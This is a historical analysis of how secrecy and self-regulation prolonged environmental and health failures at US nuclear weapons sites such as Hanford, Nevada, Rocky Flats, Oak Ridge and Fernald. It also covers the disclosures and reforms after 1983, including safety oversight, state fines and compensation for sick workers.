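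Regulators decided in 2006 that the refuge land was safe for any use and had never needed cleanup. The citizens' groups object to how the contractor tested it. Outside the areas of known contamination, workers took five soil samples from each 30-acre block and mixed them into one, so each sample represented six acres and the testing could easily miss a small hot spot. The contractor reasoned that mixing gave a fairer picture of the whole block. Mixing does give a fairer picture of a visitor's average exposure, but not of what a construction crew might dig up.

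The petition quotes two official documents that partly support the groups. GAO found that DOE had skipped independent checks on the quality of the cleanup data. In 2005 the federal agency that assesses toxic sites said the contamination posed no public health hazard as long as access remained restricted, and that any plan to admit the public would need careful review. Neither document described the refuge as dangerous. David Abelson, who headed a coalition of neighboring local governments, accepted nearly everything Lipsky said about the plant's past but not his claim that the cleanup was unsafe. He added in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Site Still Unsafe, Says Ex-FBI Agent* that the local governments had received all the information they had asked for.

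The seized records might help settle the argument by showing where the plant's operators had spilled or buried waste. Colorado's health department wrote to the Justice Department in March 2019 to support releasing them, according to Boulder Council Hotline's *CDPHE requests DOJ press for release of GJ documents*. Later that year, the Justice Department said it could not find the grand jury's files, some 62 to 65 boxes, Conran reported in *Department of Justice Can't Find Files From Rocky Flats Grand Jury Investigation*. Some grand jury papers turned up at the Denver Public Library, among more than 180 boxes that Finesilver and his wife had donated, according to Westword.

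In September 2019 a federal judge refused to order the government to hand over the records because the groups had cited no law entitling them to access (Lexis Legal News, 2019). In March 2020 a federal judge gave the government 60 days to say whether it had the records (Lexis Legal News, *Judge Orders Government to File Report About Possession of Grand Jury Documents*, 2020).

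## How did secrecy let these failures last for decades?

Secrecy better explains why people near the weapons complex learned so little for so long than why radiation reached them. Hanford cut its iodine releases by more than 99 percent while the release figures were all still secret. Rocky Flats kept breaking waste laws for years after Colorado officials had the evidence in their files. Secrecy caused a delay only if officials hid information that someone outside the complex would have been willing and able to act on.

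| Case | Who knew | From when | Would disclosure have revealed a weapons secret? | What changed afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanford's iodine releases | The site's radiation specialists, later the AEC | Almost from the start, in 1944–45 | Exact figures might have hinted at plutonium output; a plain warning would not | Dose and thyroid studies, then lawsuits; the big releases had ended decades earlier |
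| Nevada fallout | AEC test staff and commissioners | 1951 for dust on the ground; about 1955 for iodine in milk | No; everyone knew about the explosions | Compensation from 1990; open-air tests had ended by 1963 |
| Plutonium injections | Manhattan Project and AEC medical officials | 1945 | The word "plutonium" might have, until August 1945; the lack of consent would not | Apologies and compensation; the injections had stopped in 1947 |
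| Rocky Flats waste | The plant's operators and owner, later state officials | 1959 for leaking drums; 1985 for hazardous waste violations | Mostly no | Production stopped and never resumed |

The revelations helped end the activity itself only at Rocky Flats. In the other cases, the exposures had already ended, but ignorance about them had lasted for decades. During that time, people went without medical advice and researchers lost evidence. Secrecy may also have prolonged some of the exposures, and the best evidence for this comes from milk in Utah.

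### Utah in 1953 and 1962

After the Harry test of May 1953, the Public Health Service took a milk sample from a store carton in St. George. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997), an article from an institute critical of the weapons program, points out that most families in southwestern Utah drank milk from their own cows.

Nine years later, on July 7, 1962, Robert Pendleton, a biologist at the University of Utah, was measuring natural radiation with students near Salt Lake City when a dust cloud from the previous day's Nevada test passed over. Their readings rose to about 100 times normal. Pendleton tested milk from local farms, found iodine-131, and pressed the state to act. Mays (1966), in *Thyroid Irradiation in Utah Infants Exposed to Iodine 131*, calls what followed the first official attempt in the United States to keep fallout out of food.

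State and city health officials asked dairies to feed their cows hay cut before the fallout, or to send contaminated milk to factories that made cheese and other products that keep. About two-thirds of the 759 producers around Salt Lake City did one or the other. The program was voluntary, and the dairies and health agencies absorbed the cost. *Protection Against I-131 in Utah*, by Thompson, Winn and Thatcher, describes it from inside the state health department. At the ranch with the most contaminated milk, someone drinking a liter a day would have taken in about 800,000 picocuries of radioactive iodine (a picocurie is a trillionth of a curie), more than 20 times the federal guide for a whole year.

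The Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman and the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that some states had acted too early. The states had the power to act without the council's permission. In September, the council announced that its own guides should not apply to fallout without further study.

The AEC's attitude had apparently changed much less than Utah's ability to check the agency's assurances. By 1962 a university and a health department had instruments, a published limit, and authority over milk. This is the closest comparison in the record of the same failure with and without outside checking, but it is imperfect because scientists also understood the milk problem much better by then and Americans had been arguing about fallout for years.

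The AEC had treated film manufacturers much better than dairy farmers all along. Eisenbud, the head of an AEC safety laboratory, recalls in his memo *Cooperation with the Photographic Industry* (1954) that during the spring 1953 test series, which included Harry, his staff contacted the manufacturers' association every day for several days after each shot, including weekends, to pass on the predicted path of the cloud and the areas where fallout would probably land. The forecasts went to the association's secretary, not to the industry committee that was cleared for secret material, so the AEC evidently did not consider them secret.

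Kodak put its losses at $276,701 since the start of 1951 and had threatened to sue, while a family in St. George had no instruments and no idea that it had lost anything. A more innocent explanation is that radiation fogs film at levels officials sincerely thought harmless to people, although they held that belief without measuring what people were drinking.

Real secrecy rules hurt even the film companies. In 1954 Eisenbud's office could give out only the test dates that military officials had approved. One paper manufacturer, told to expect tests until the end of June, decided it could not wait and restarted its machines. It had to throw away contaminated paper, and the tests ended within about a week.

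### Sixty days of milk

A film company that received a warning could protect itself by waiting. Las Vegas Sun's *Study's slow release may mean more thyroid cases* quotes an industry official who said that firms held suspect materials for a few months while the iodine decayed. The same method works for milk. After 60 days, the share of iodine-131 left is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60/8.04} \approx 0.006$$

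so storage removes more than 99 percent of it. Fresh milk does not keep for 60 days, but canned and powdered milk do, and many American babies already drank formula made from canned milk.

A warning did not need to be quick, either. Measurements on Utah farms in 1962 suggested that iodine in milk climbs steadily for about nine days after fallout lands, then halves every 5.8 days. If the peak concentration is $C$ per liter, a child who drinks a liter a day takes in a total of

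$$C\left(\frac{9}{2} + \frac{5.8}{\ln 2}\right) \approx 12.9\,C$$

and only about $2.7\,C$ of that in the first week. A warning that came a full week late could therefore have prevented nearly 80 percent of the intake.

Other measurements suggest there was less time for a useful warning. Harold Knapp of the AEC tracked iodine from a small test in July 1962 and reported in *Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids* that it peaked within four days and then halved about every five days. If the iodine rose steadily to that peak, a warning after two days would have prevented about 95 percent of the intake, but one after a week only about half. Knapp's lowest estimate of the dose to an infant in St. George after the Harry test was 120 rads. If every parent had followed a warning issued two days after the test, that dose would have been six or seven rads.

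In 1953, about 700 children under two lived in Washington County, which includes St. George. Replacing a liter of milk a day for each of them for 60 days would have taken 42,000 liters and cost about $10,500, at roughly 25 cents a liter. Doing this for each of the 29 tests that dropped significant fallout on Utah through 1958 would have cost around $300,000, slightly more than Kodak's losses by late 1953.

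This estimate covers one county. A national warning would have cost far more, and some parents might have stopped giving their children milk. In 1969 the Federal Radiation Council's chairman defended its policy by saying that diverting milk would have caused malnutrition. Switching to powdered milk would have avoided most of that risk. In 1962 a few Salt Lake City families did cut milk from their children's diet, but others switched to powder.

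The main risk of a warning was political. Commissioner Zuckert already feared that another incident could end testing in the United States, and telling mothers to throw away their milk would have been one. The AEC had already announced the tests, so a warning would have given the Soviet Union nothing it could use, and withholding it protected the program from the American public's reaction.

### Why so little came out later

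Officials kept quiet at the time because they feared an outcry, but the information stayed hidden for 30 or 40 years partly because nothing required anyone to review it. Just before the AEC began work, the Tolman Committee advised that releasing secrets within years, not decades, would serve the country's long-run interest. ACHRE's *National Security and Governmental Prestige* finds that in practice, information that was born secret often stayed secret. Officials who kept a secret benefited at once, while the harmful consequences came much later. A Hanford manager who was 40 when he approved short cooling times in 1945 would have been about 81 when the documents came out.

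Secrecy had also spread well beyond weapons, as the 1947 memo on human experiments shows, and officials later concealed information informally, without classifying it. It is therefore hard to say how much of the delay was due to classification itself. Even if the law had covered only bomb designs, officials who feared embarrassment could still have withheld reports.

Many reports remained out of view, though not always on purpose. The Openness Advisory Panel's *Responsible Openness* (1997), a review for the Department of Energy, concluded that most of the department's documents were unclassified but that many were effectively unavailable because it managed them so badly. The department had trouble finding its own records, so its managers knew little about what their predecessors had done. An agency that expects no outside readers has less reason to keep good files, though many open agencies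 also keep poor ones.

### Scientists who disagreed

Knapp had trouble with his colleagues rather than with the classification rules. In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, Knapp (1963) worked out how much iodine appears in milk for a given amount of fallout, so anyone could estimate children's doses from the AEC's old ground readings. The results embarrassed the AEC, which had called the fallout harmless.

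Gordon Dunning, a senior AEC safety official, wrote a long memo of objections to the paper. Woodruff first forwarded only Dunning's technical points, then sent the whole memo and endorsed all of it (Woodruff 1963, *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*). According to Ortmeyer and Makhijani, the AEC tried to suppress the paper. It came out anyway, with a review committee's note that readers should treat its specific conclusions with "considerable reservation". All 161 pages appeared in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Fallout, Radiation Standards, and Countermeasures* (1963), the record of hearings that August.

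Knapp had left the AEC by the time he answered his critics on June 27 (Knapp, 1963). He was writing from a weapons analysis institute at the Pentagon, so he had presumably kept his security clearance. The hearings came less than six months after his March paper. There was a longer delay before he started, when the AEC had ten years of ground readings and nobody there had published this calculation. Mays, at the University of Utah, and a citizens' group of scientists in St. Louis independently reached the same conclusion at about the same time. The St. Louis group used monitoring data that the AEC had published.

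Two years later, the Public Health Service planned to examine about 2,000 schoolchildren in southern Utah. In *PHS Studies in Utah*, Dunning (1965) told a colleague that he and the AEC's biology director had concluded that trying to stop the study "might do more harm than good to the Commission". Dunning then telephoned Edward Weiss, the Public Health Service official responsible, and suggested that there were better reasons for the study than fallout. He also hoped to avert "a potential fallout scare". He had real objections to the statistics, and later arguments about leukemia in Utah suggest that some caution was justified, but in his memo he also considered the AEC's publicity problem. The service did examine children in the region. Weiss's paper on leukemia deaths stayed unpublished, and the public learned of it only in 1979.

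John Gofman, who had served on the committee that reviewed Knapp's report, ran the biomedical division at the AEC's Livermore laboratory. In 1966, his colleague Arthur Tamplin published a study with Leonard Fisher that estimated infants' thyroid doses from the Nevada tests in places as far away as Albany, New York, where the estimate was about 15 rads. The study was public 31 years before the National Cancer Institute's report, but it had little effect on policy.

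In 1969 Gofman and Tamplin calculated that if every American received the highest average dose that federal rules allowed, 0.17 rem a year (for X-rays and gamma rays, one rem is about one rad), there would be at least 16,000 extra cancer deaths annually. The AEC rejected the calculation and replied, correctly, that real doses were far lower. Over the next few years Tamplin lost most of his staff and Gofman lost funding for his cancer research, and both eventually left. The AEC denied punishing them. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year on the same assumption and called the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overestimated the risk, but by much less than the AEC's reaction implied.

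In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh to study the health of its workers, including those at Hanford. In 1974 a Washington State health official, Samuel Milham, reported extra cancer deaths among Hanford workers. The AEC wanted Mancuso to say publicly that his data showed no extra deaths. He refused, because he thought it was too early to tell. The government ended his contract in 1977 and moved the work to its own contractors.

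That year, Mancuso and the British epidemiologists Alice Stewart and George Kneale published an analysis that found extra cancers at low doses. Other researchers criticized their methods. Ethel Gilbert, then working for Battelle at Hanford, found no overall excess but did find an association with two uncommon cancers. Mancuso may well have been wrong about the size of the effect. The damage came from giving the data to scientists who depended on the agency, because independent researchers had to fight until about 1990 for the access they needed to settle the question.

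None of these people went to prison or, as far as is known, lost a clearance for what they published. The AEC and its successors instead used their control over most of the money for radiation research and nearly all the records of exposure. Companies have done the same without a secrecy law. In the 1930s asbestos manufacturers paid for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York on condition that they owned the results. When some of the mice developed tumors, the companies kept that finding out of the published report.

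### Causes that did not need secrecy

Production pressure is a good explanation for the wartime releases at Hanford and the pace of testing in Nevada. A 1954 AEC report noted that testing in late fall, when storms were least likely, would somewhat reduce total fallout over the country, and Ortmeyer and Makhijani say officials largely ignored it. But production pressure explains little of the secrecy in the decades afterward. Hanford made much more plutonium in the 1950s than in 1945 while releasing far less iodine, and meeting production schedules did not require hiding the old figures.

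Scientific ignorance excuses some of the early failures, but the AEC could not plead ignorance about milk for the tests of 1957 and 1958. In the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998), the record of a 1997 hearing, Senator Harry Reid of Nevada argued that well-meaning officials had convinced themselves the risk was negligible, and that its size became clear only much later. This is fair for Hanford in 1945, when nobody had worked out the importance of milk. It is a reasonable partial defense for May 1953, although Hanford biologists were measuring radioactive iodine in sheep's milk that same year. In 1954 a dairy journal warned that milk from cows near a nuclear accident could be dangerous. In 1955 three Hanford scientists, including Herbert Parker, told a United Nations conference that the permitted level of iodine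 in air was 10,000 times too high for grazing animals.

Much of the damage from self-regulation did not depend on secrecy. After the federal hazardous waste law took effect in November 1980, the Department of Energy repeatedly claimed exemptions for Rocky Flats, according to Special Grand Jury 89-2. In 1983 it claimed that the whole plant was exempt, and in 1984 that waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous was exempt. It gave up part of that claim in 1986 but argued the next year that the law did not cover plutonium-bearing residues, until a judge ruled against it in 1990. The delay lasted nearly ten years and required no classified documents. The jurors gave four reasons why the violations lasted so long, none of which was classification: the department's indifference, its deliberate evasion of the law, weak state and federal regulators, and the operators' excuse that they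 could not run the plant legally.

Secrecy helped the department keep its regulators out. In 1987 it sought a permit for a new waste incinerator, then refused to let the EPA inspect the incinerator to check the application. A chemical company would have found it much harder to turn inspectors away on grounds of "national security." But the EPA could not fine another federal agency even when it had evidence, and the department would not sign any compliance agreement that contained automatic fines.

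The lawsuits depended on disclosure, but government immunity could also defeat plaintiffs who had the documents. The plaintiffs in *Allen* had the AEC's records and still lost on appeal. At Hanford, people could sue the contractors instead, and their lawsuits, which came four years after the documents were released, produced some payments.

Contractor incentives matter most at Rocky Flats, where Rockwell's bonuses did not depend on environmental compliance. Those incentives cannot explain the failures in Nevada, where government employees with no bonuses at stake made the main decisions about warnings, or why officials hid the plutonium injections.

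### What other cases suggest

Private companies have kept comparable secrets for just as long. In 1935, executives at two asbestos manufacturers agreed in letters that the less said about the hazard, the better. The letters surfaced in a lawsuit 42 years later, in 1977, and the same number of years separates Hanford's first releases from the documents of 1986. DuPont, Hanford's wartime operator, found the chemical PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia plant in 1984, and residents learned of it only around 2001. These cases show that long concealment can happen without classification, but they are among the worst known, so they don't show that it is usual for companies. In both cases, lawyers forced the companies to hand over their files.

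Civilian nuclear power is the usual example given in favor of outside regulation. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the public knew within hours, and a presidential commission reported in seven months. The plant released roughly 15 curies of iodine-131, about as much as Hanford released every seven minutes in October 1945. The release was small mostly because power reactors do not dissolve their fuel and this one stood inside a sealed building, so the speed of disclosure is a fairer comparison. Until 1975, the AEC both promoted and regulated commercial reactors, and during that period it kept an alarming study of possible accidents from the public for eight years, although the study contained no weapons secrets.

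Windscale may be the most useful comparison, because the British reactor there made plutonium for bombs. Wolff's *Milk Contamination in the Windscale Incident* describes how the authorities found high levels of iodine in local milk after the 1957 fire and had no emergency standard to apply. They improvised a limit of 0.1 microcuries per liter and condemned about 250,000 gallons of milk from 600 herds. The British government warned people about the milk even though it suppressed the full inquiry report for three decades. However, a fire is harder to pass off as routine than smokestack emissions are, and this one released only as much iodine as Hanford did in five to nine days at its October 1945 rate.

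At the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, secrecy was nearly total, and the country had no free press or independent courts to challenge it. From 1949 the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers drank from, and later studies found higher rates of leukemia and other cancers among them. A waste tank exploded in 1957, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The CIA also had reports of the accident and kept them secret until 1977. Mayak fits the idea that fewer outside checks lead to worse harm. But the Soviet program was also poorer and more rushed than the American one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from those differences.

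Secrecy does not by itself make an organization unsafe. The US Navy's reactor program is also highly secret, yet by its own account it has never had a reactor accident at sea.

### How much secrecy explains

The evidence is strongest that secrecy prolonged these failures by stopping outsiders from checking and people from protecting themselves. Utah acted within weeks of getting measurements, and film companies protected their products once they had forecasts. At Hanford, secrecy is very probably the main reason nobody outside the site could ask about the failures there before 1986. The officials who hid the plutonium injections wrote down their motives, so there is little doubt about secrecy's role in that case.

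The evidence for the other mechanisms is more mixed. Secrecy clearly spread from facts about weapons to embarrassing facts, but nobody can say how many years this added to the failures, because informal secrecy could have had the same effect. The lost chance to sue mattered at Hanford, but much less in Nevada, where immunity would probably have defeated the downwinders' lawsuits anyway. Managers escaped the consequences of their decisions, but indemnities and immunity also protected them, and no case separates those effects from the effect of secrecy. The agencies pushed out or cut off some critics, mainly by controlling money and data, and secrecy made that control easier to keep.

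Self-regulation mattered at least as much as secrecy, and each made the other worse. Secrecy kept potential critics uninformed, and under self-regulation most of the people who did know had no power to stop production. Publishing Hanford's figures in 1950 would probably have changed a great deal for the families downwind, but full disclosure about Rocky Flats in 1985 might have changed little until someone could fine the Department of Energy or search the plant.

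## What brought the failures to light, and what did reform change?

The concealment broke down between 1983 and 1989, mainly because people outside the weapons complex used laws Congress had not written with nuclear weapons in mind. The Freedom of Information Act let reporters and residents demand documents, and the environmental laws of the 1970s let citizens' groups and states sue. The reforms that followed gave outsiders power over the complex's chemical waste, but DOE still sets and enforces most of the rules for its own radioactive material.

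### Mercury at Oak Ridge

Hydrogen bombs use lithium-6, which makes up about 7 percent of natural lithium. In the 1950s the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge extracted it with mercury. Lithium-6 dissolves in mercury a little more readily than lithium-7, the common form. Operators pumped mercury containing dissolved lithium through packed columns, where it mixed with a solution of lithium hydroxide in water. At each contact some lithium-6 moved into the mercury and some lithium-7 moved out, and repeated contact separated the two well enough to use. The process used more than 20 million pounds of mercury, and for several years Y-12 held most of the world's supply.

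The fans that protected workers at Y-12 blew mercury vapor outside, and liquid mercury leaked into storm drains that fed East Fork Poplar Creek, which runs through the city of Oak Ridge. Y-12 staff sampled the creek every week from the early 1950s, mostly to keep track of an expensive material. In 1955, staff at K-25, a neighboring plant, noticed a sharp rise in mercury downstream and suspected Y-12 was the source.

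In the late 1960s scientists learned that microbes in water turn mercury into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and can damage the brains of unborn children. Y-12 staff found elevated mercury in the creek's fish in 1970, but officials posted no warning for another 12 years. Because the lithium work was classified, staff elsewhere at Oak Ridge did not know that Y-12 had lost any mercury. K-25 staff began sampling sediment in 1975 because they feared that their own plant was responsible. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed a monitoring program in the mid-1970s, but the government's local office refused to fund it.

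In 1977 two employees of Union Carbide, which ran Y-12, spent two weeks working out where the mercury had gone. In a ten-page report, they wrote that the plant had lost about 550,000 pounds to the environment and could not account for another 1.9 million. The government classified the report because the amount of mercury was secret. Shriver and Cable, in *Government Reveals Oak Ridge Mercury Releases*, say instead that officials marked it "business confidential", which would imply that there was no security reason. They are probably wrong, since the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and some leaders in 1980s, part 3* (2012) also describes the version released later as declassified. But the security reason was weak by 1977, because Y-12 had stopped separating lithium in the early 1960s, and officials could have warned people about the fish without giving the figure.

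In December 1981 Steve Gough, a biologist at the Oak Ridge laboratory, and his brother Larry, a government geochemist, collected plants near the creek to support a proposal for a larger study. One sample contained more mercury than the U.S. Geological Survey's laboratory had ever measured in a plant, according to Shriver and Cable. The Oak Ridge laboratory confiscated the samples and reprimanded Steve for taking them without permission. He left in June 1982.

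That year Tennessee officials heard in talks with DOE that classified reports on mercury losses existed, and a state employee mentioned them to a newspaper. The *Appalachian Observer*, a local paper, learned of the reports and of Gough's story. In November it filed a Freedom of Information Act request for every report on mercury spills. DOE released a declassified version of the 1977 report on May 17, 1983. At a congressional hearing in Oak Ridge that July, a Tennessee official testified that DOE had led him to believe that losses were no more than 200,000 pounds.

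Newspapers reported that 2.4 million pounds of mercury were lost or missing, and some later accounts say that all of it went into streams. Much of it never left the plant, and workers later recovered some from old equipment. The Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel's *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999), the report of a panel that Tennessee appointed, puts the releases at about 70,000 pounds to the air and 280,000 to the creek. *History of mercury use and environmental contamination* also counts mercury in the soil and rock under the buildings, and estimates the total loss at about 3 percent of the 11 million kilograms used:

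$$0.03 \times 11{,}000{,}000 \text{ kg} = 330{,}000 \text{ kg} \approx 730{,}000 \text{ pounds}$$

DOE's own 2014 figure was close to this, at 700,000 pounds of mercury (Nartker, 2014, *DOE Says 700,000 Pounds of Mercury Released at Y-12*).

The state panel thought the releases had probably harmed some people. The greatest danger was to the unborn children of women who regularly ate fish from the contaminated creeks and rivers. Between 1953 and 1977 many of them received more methylmercury than the highest dose at which studies had found no effect. The panel put their number "nearer to 100 than to 1,000". *Off-Site Exposure* describes a pilot survey that found safe levels of mercury in Oak Ridge residents' hair and urine, but the results are weak evidence about exposure in the 1950s because most mercury leaves the body within months.

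The delay at Oak Ridge therefore did harm that is hard to find at Hanford, where the large releases had ended decades before outsiders knew of them. People were still eating contaminated fish in the 1970s, after Y-12 staff had found mercury in the creek's fish and scientists understood the danger. A warning sign on the riverbank in 1970 could have prevented some of this exposure.

### *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel*

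In September 1983 two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued DOE over Y-12, and the State of Tennessee joined them. The plant had no permit for its hazardous waste, and more than 200 pipes emptied into East Fork Poplar Creek without a Clean Water Act permit. The hazardous waste law does not apply where it is inconsistent with the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE argued that the two laws conflicted so broadly that its weapons plants were entirely exempt.

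In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, Taylor (1984) rejected all three of DOE's reasons. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred states from regulating it, but it did not deny that Y-12 was already subject to state rules under other environmental laws. DOE also cited its power to set its own health and safety standards, but the judge answered that nothing made this power exclusive.

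DOE's remaining argument was that the hazardous waste law would expose Restricted Data, because it gives inspectors and the public access to information. Taylor agreed that the law could not require such a disclosure, but he put the burden on DOE to show that it would, and DOE had only asserted it. He wrote that he could no more assume a conflict than he could assume that the law would force private companies to reveal trade secrets. If a real conflict arose, the President could exempt the plant, and DOE had apparently never asked him to.

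ELR's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984) dates the ruling to April 13. Two months earlier, in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984), the Justice Department had sided with EPA against DOE. EPA wanted to compare that act with the Atomic Energy Act rule by rule. DOE could still avoid a particular rule that would reveal Restricted Data, stop authorized work or conflict with a need unique to making nuclear materials, and a state could not use a permit to veto a weapons plant.

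Taylor ordered DOE to apply for permits "with all deliberate speed", but he imposed no fine or injunction because Y-12 was essential to national defense and DOE had agreed to make improvements. The law still did not cover purely radioactive waste, but regulators gained some oversight of the plants. DOE's *Environmental Compliance* describes how EPA and Tennessee later issued permits for the Oak Ridge plants, inspected them and took part in monitoring.

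In 1991 DOE also agreed to pay for independent health studies, and it eventually gave Tennessee about $14 million. The state chose the contractors and appointed the panel that supervised them, so the scientists, unlike Thomas Mancuso, did not depend on DOE for their next contract. The panel persuaded DOE to declassify documents it needed. The studies also covered iodine-131 from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had reached children through the milk of family cows and goats between 1944 and 1956. They estimated that the iodine had caused or would cause 25 to 150 extra thyroid cancers within 124 miles of the laboratory.

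### Fernald, Chernobyl and the shutdowns

Fernald's official name was the Feed Materials Production Center, and some neighbors thought it made animal feed. In late 1984 they learned that a faulty dust collector had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium dust. They also learned that uranium had contaminated three private wells and that DOE had known since 1981. Lisa Crawford, whose family rented a house with one of the wells, joined her neighbors in suing the plant's operator in January 1985. In 1988 a congressional committee published evidence that officials had known about Fernald's releases for decades. A later CDC study estimated that the plant would cause about 85 extra lung cancer deaths (range 25 to 309) among people who had lived nearby, mostly because of radon gas from stored waste.

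The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave Congress a more urgent reason to examine the weapons plants. Like the Chernobyl reactor, Hanford's N Reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and had no full containment building. The designs differed in important ways, but DOE shut the N Reactor down in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. A National Academies committee then reviewed all of DOE's production reactors. It concluded in October 1987 that the department relied too heavily on its contractors for safety and needed an independent overseer.

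DOE stopped the last three production reactors at Savannah River in 1988. That fall a congressional hearing made public a 1985 memo by an engineer at DuPont, which operated the site, listing 30 serious reactor incidents there. The public had not heard of them, though some were about 30 years old. Fernald stopped production in the summer of 1989, a few weeks after the raid on Rocky Flats.

The plants stayed closed partly for safety reasons and partly because the country no longer needed what they made. In early 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium", and within four years the Soviet Union no longer existed. The same revelations in 1955 probably would not have closed any plants.

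### Which channels worked

Disclosure usually needed an insider who had written something down and an outsider with the power to demand it.

| Site or program | What insiders knew or tried | What made it public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | Scientists asked for money to monitor the creek; Gough took samples | A newspaper's records request, 1983 |
| Fernald | Staff measured uranium in neighbors' wells | Disclosures in 1984, then lawsuits |
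| Hanford | Staff recorded the iodine releases for decades | Records requests by a reporter and citizens' groups, 1986 |
| Savannah River | An engineer listed the worst reactor incidents | A congressional hearing, 1988 |
| Rocky Flats | Jim Stone collected documents on waste | The FBI, which raided the plant in 1989 |
| Plutonium injections | The AEC ran its own inquiry in 1974 | A newspaper investigation and then the Energy Secretary, 1993 |

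Internal reporting within the secrecy system produced good information but led to very little action. Officials had the 1977 mercury report for about five years before anyone posted a warning about the fish. For decades, a congressional committee with full access to secrets did not force the plants to change. Insiders who pressed the matter had little protection.

But the outside channels would have found much less without the insiders' records. The *Observer* needed an existing report to request, and the way Gough was treated helped lead its editor to the story. Some people with access to secrets did get results later, including the staff of GAO and ACHRE and the Tennessee panel. They reported to someone other than the officials who ran the plants, and they could publish their conclusions.

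### A board that cannot give orders

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Members and staff hold security clearances, so DOE cannot cite secrecy to keep them out of a plant. The board reviews designs and safety standards, investigates accidents and stations inspectors at the main sites.

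The board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must accept or reject each one in writing, with reasons. Both documents are normally public. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the President. The board cannot fine DOE, close a plant or order a repair, so it relies on the threat of public embarrassment. This has worked reasonably well, since DOE has accepted most of the recommendations at least in part. But in 2018 DOE issued an order that narrowed the board's access to facilities and staff. The board objected, and the next year Congress rewrote the law to spell out the board's right of access.

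In 1995 an advisory committee went further, recommending that an outside regulator oversee DOE's nuclear safety. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary later endorsed the idea. DOE tested it at a few sites with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and dropped it in 1999.

### Fines for federal sites

The *Hodel* ruling shows that environmental law already applied to weapons plants before 1992, so Shriver and Cable overstate when they write that the military was exempt from environmental regulation until that year. But states had no good way to punish violations. Ohio sued DOE over Fernald in 1986, and in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that states could not fine a federal agency for past violations of the hazardous waste and clean water laws, because Congress had not clearly consented to such fines.

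The Federal Facility Compliance Act, enacted that October, let states fine federal plants for hazardous waste violations as they would fine a private company. It also let EPA issue hazardous waste orders to other federal agencies. DOE had to submit plans to regulators for approval on how it would treat waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The act did not change the Clean Water Act or DOE's control over purely radioactive material.

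New Mexico used this power after February 2014, when a drum of waste from the Los Alamos laboratory burst in DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad and exposed about 20 workers to small amounts of radiation. The public heard about the release within a day or so, and DOE published its first investigation report that spring. In December the state proposed fines of about $54 million. DOE settled by agreeing to pay for roughly $74 million of roads and other projects in New Mexico. Taxpayers paid, as they usually do, so the fines probably did more to force DOE to negotiate with the state than to punish it.

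### The openness initiative

O'Leary launched her openness initiative in December 1993. She confirmed the plutonium injections, disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests (about a fifth of the total), and began releasing figures on plutonium stocks. The Department of Energy's *Building public trust* (1997), the government's formal response to ACHRE, argued that citizens cannot control a government without knowing what it is doing.

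Five months later, in August 1997, the Openness Advisory Panel credited DOE for this work but reported "ongoing lapses in providing complete and timely information". No single office or budget covered declassification and record keeping. Sites paid for both out of overhead, so managers gave them low priority. Congress had also cut funding for openness. The panel wanted staff performance reviews and contracts to reward openness, so that openness would not depend on constant pressure from the Secretary.

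It also recommended changing the Atomic Energy Act so that information would become secret only when an official decided to classify it. Congress has not made that change, so Restricted Data is still classified from the moment it is created. The Openness Advisory Panel accepted one argument for caution, that the oldest and simplest bomb designs may be the most useful to a country building its first weapon. In 1998, worried that DOE had released some weapons data by mistake, Congress required much closer review of old files before their release, and declassification slowed. The initiative was easy to reverse because it depended on one Secretary's priorities and gave outsiders no new right to documents.

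### Paying sick workers

For decades DOE covered its contractors' legal costs when they fought workers' illness claims. In August 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that workers at the uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, had handled material contaminated with plutonium without being told. DOE then dropped its opposition to compensation, and in October 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. The act pays $150,000 and medical costs to workers with cancer from radiation, and to some with lung disease from beryllium or silica. A 2004 amendment added payments of up to $250,000 for illnesses caused by toxic substances at the plants.

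For most cancers, government scientists reconstruct the worker's dose and estimate the probability that it caused the disease. This is the same probability that mattered in the Hanford lawsuits, written here with $E$ for the fractional increase in risk (0.2 for a 20 percent increase):

$$P = \frac{E}{1+E}$$

The worker qualifies if $P$ could be at least 50 percent at the upper 99 percent confidence limit. Suppose the best estimate of $E$ is 0.2, which makes the probability only 17 percent, and that this estimate is typically off by a factor of 2. The upper limit is then

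$$E_{99} = 0.2 \times 2^{2.33} \approx 1.0 \qquad\qquad P_{99} \approx 50\%$$

Under the compensation law, a worker whose cancer probably had another cause can still receive payment. Uncertainty usually helps the worker under this law, whereas poor records hurt the plaintiffs under the "doubling dose" rule that the Hanford trial court first applied. If records are too poor to estimate doses, the government can add a group of workers to a special class, whose members need only have worked at the facility long enough and have one of 22 types of cancer.

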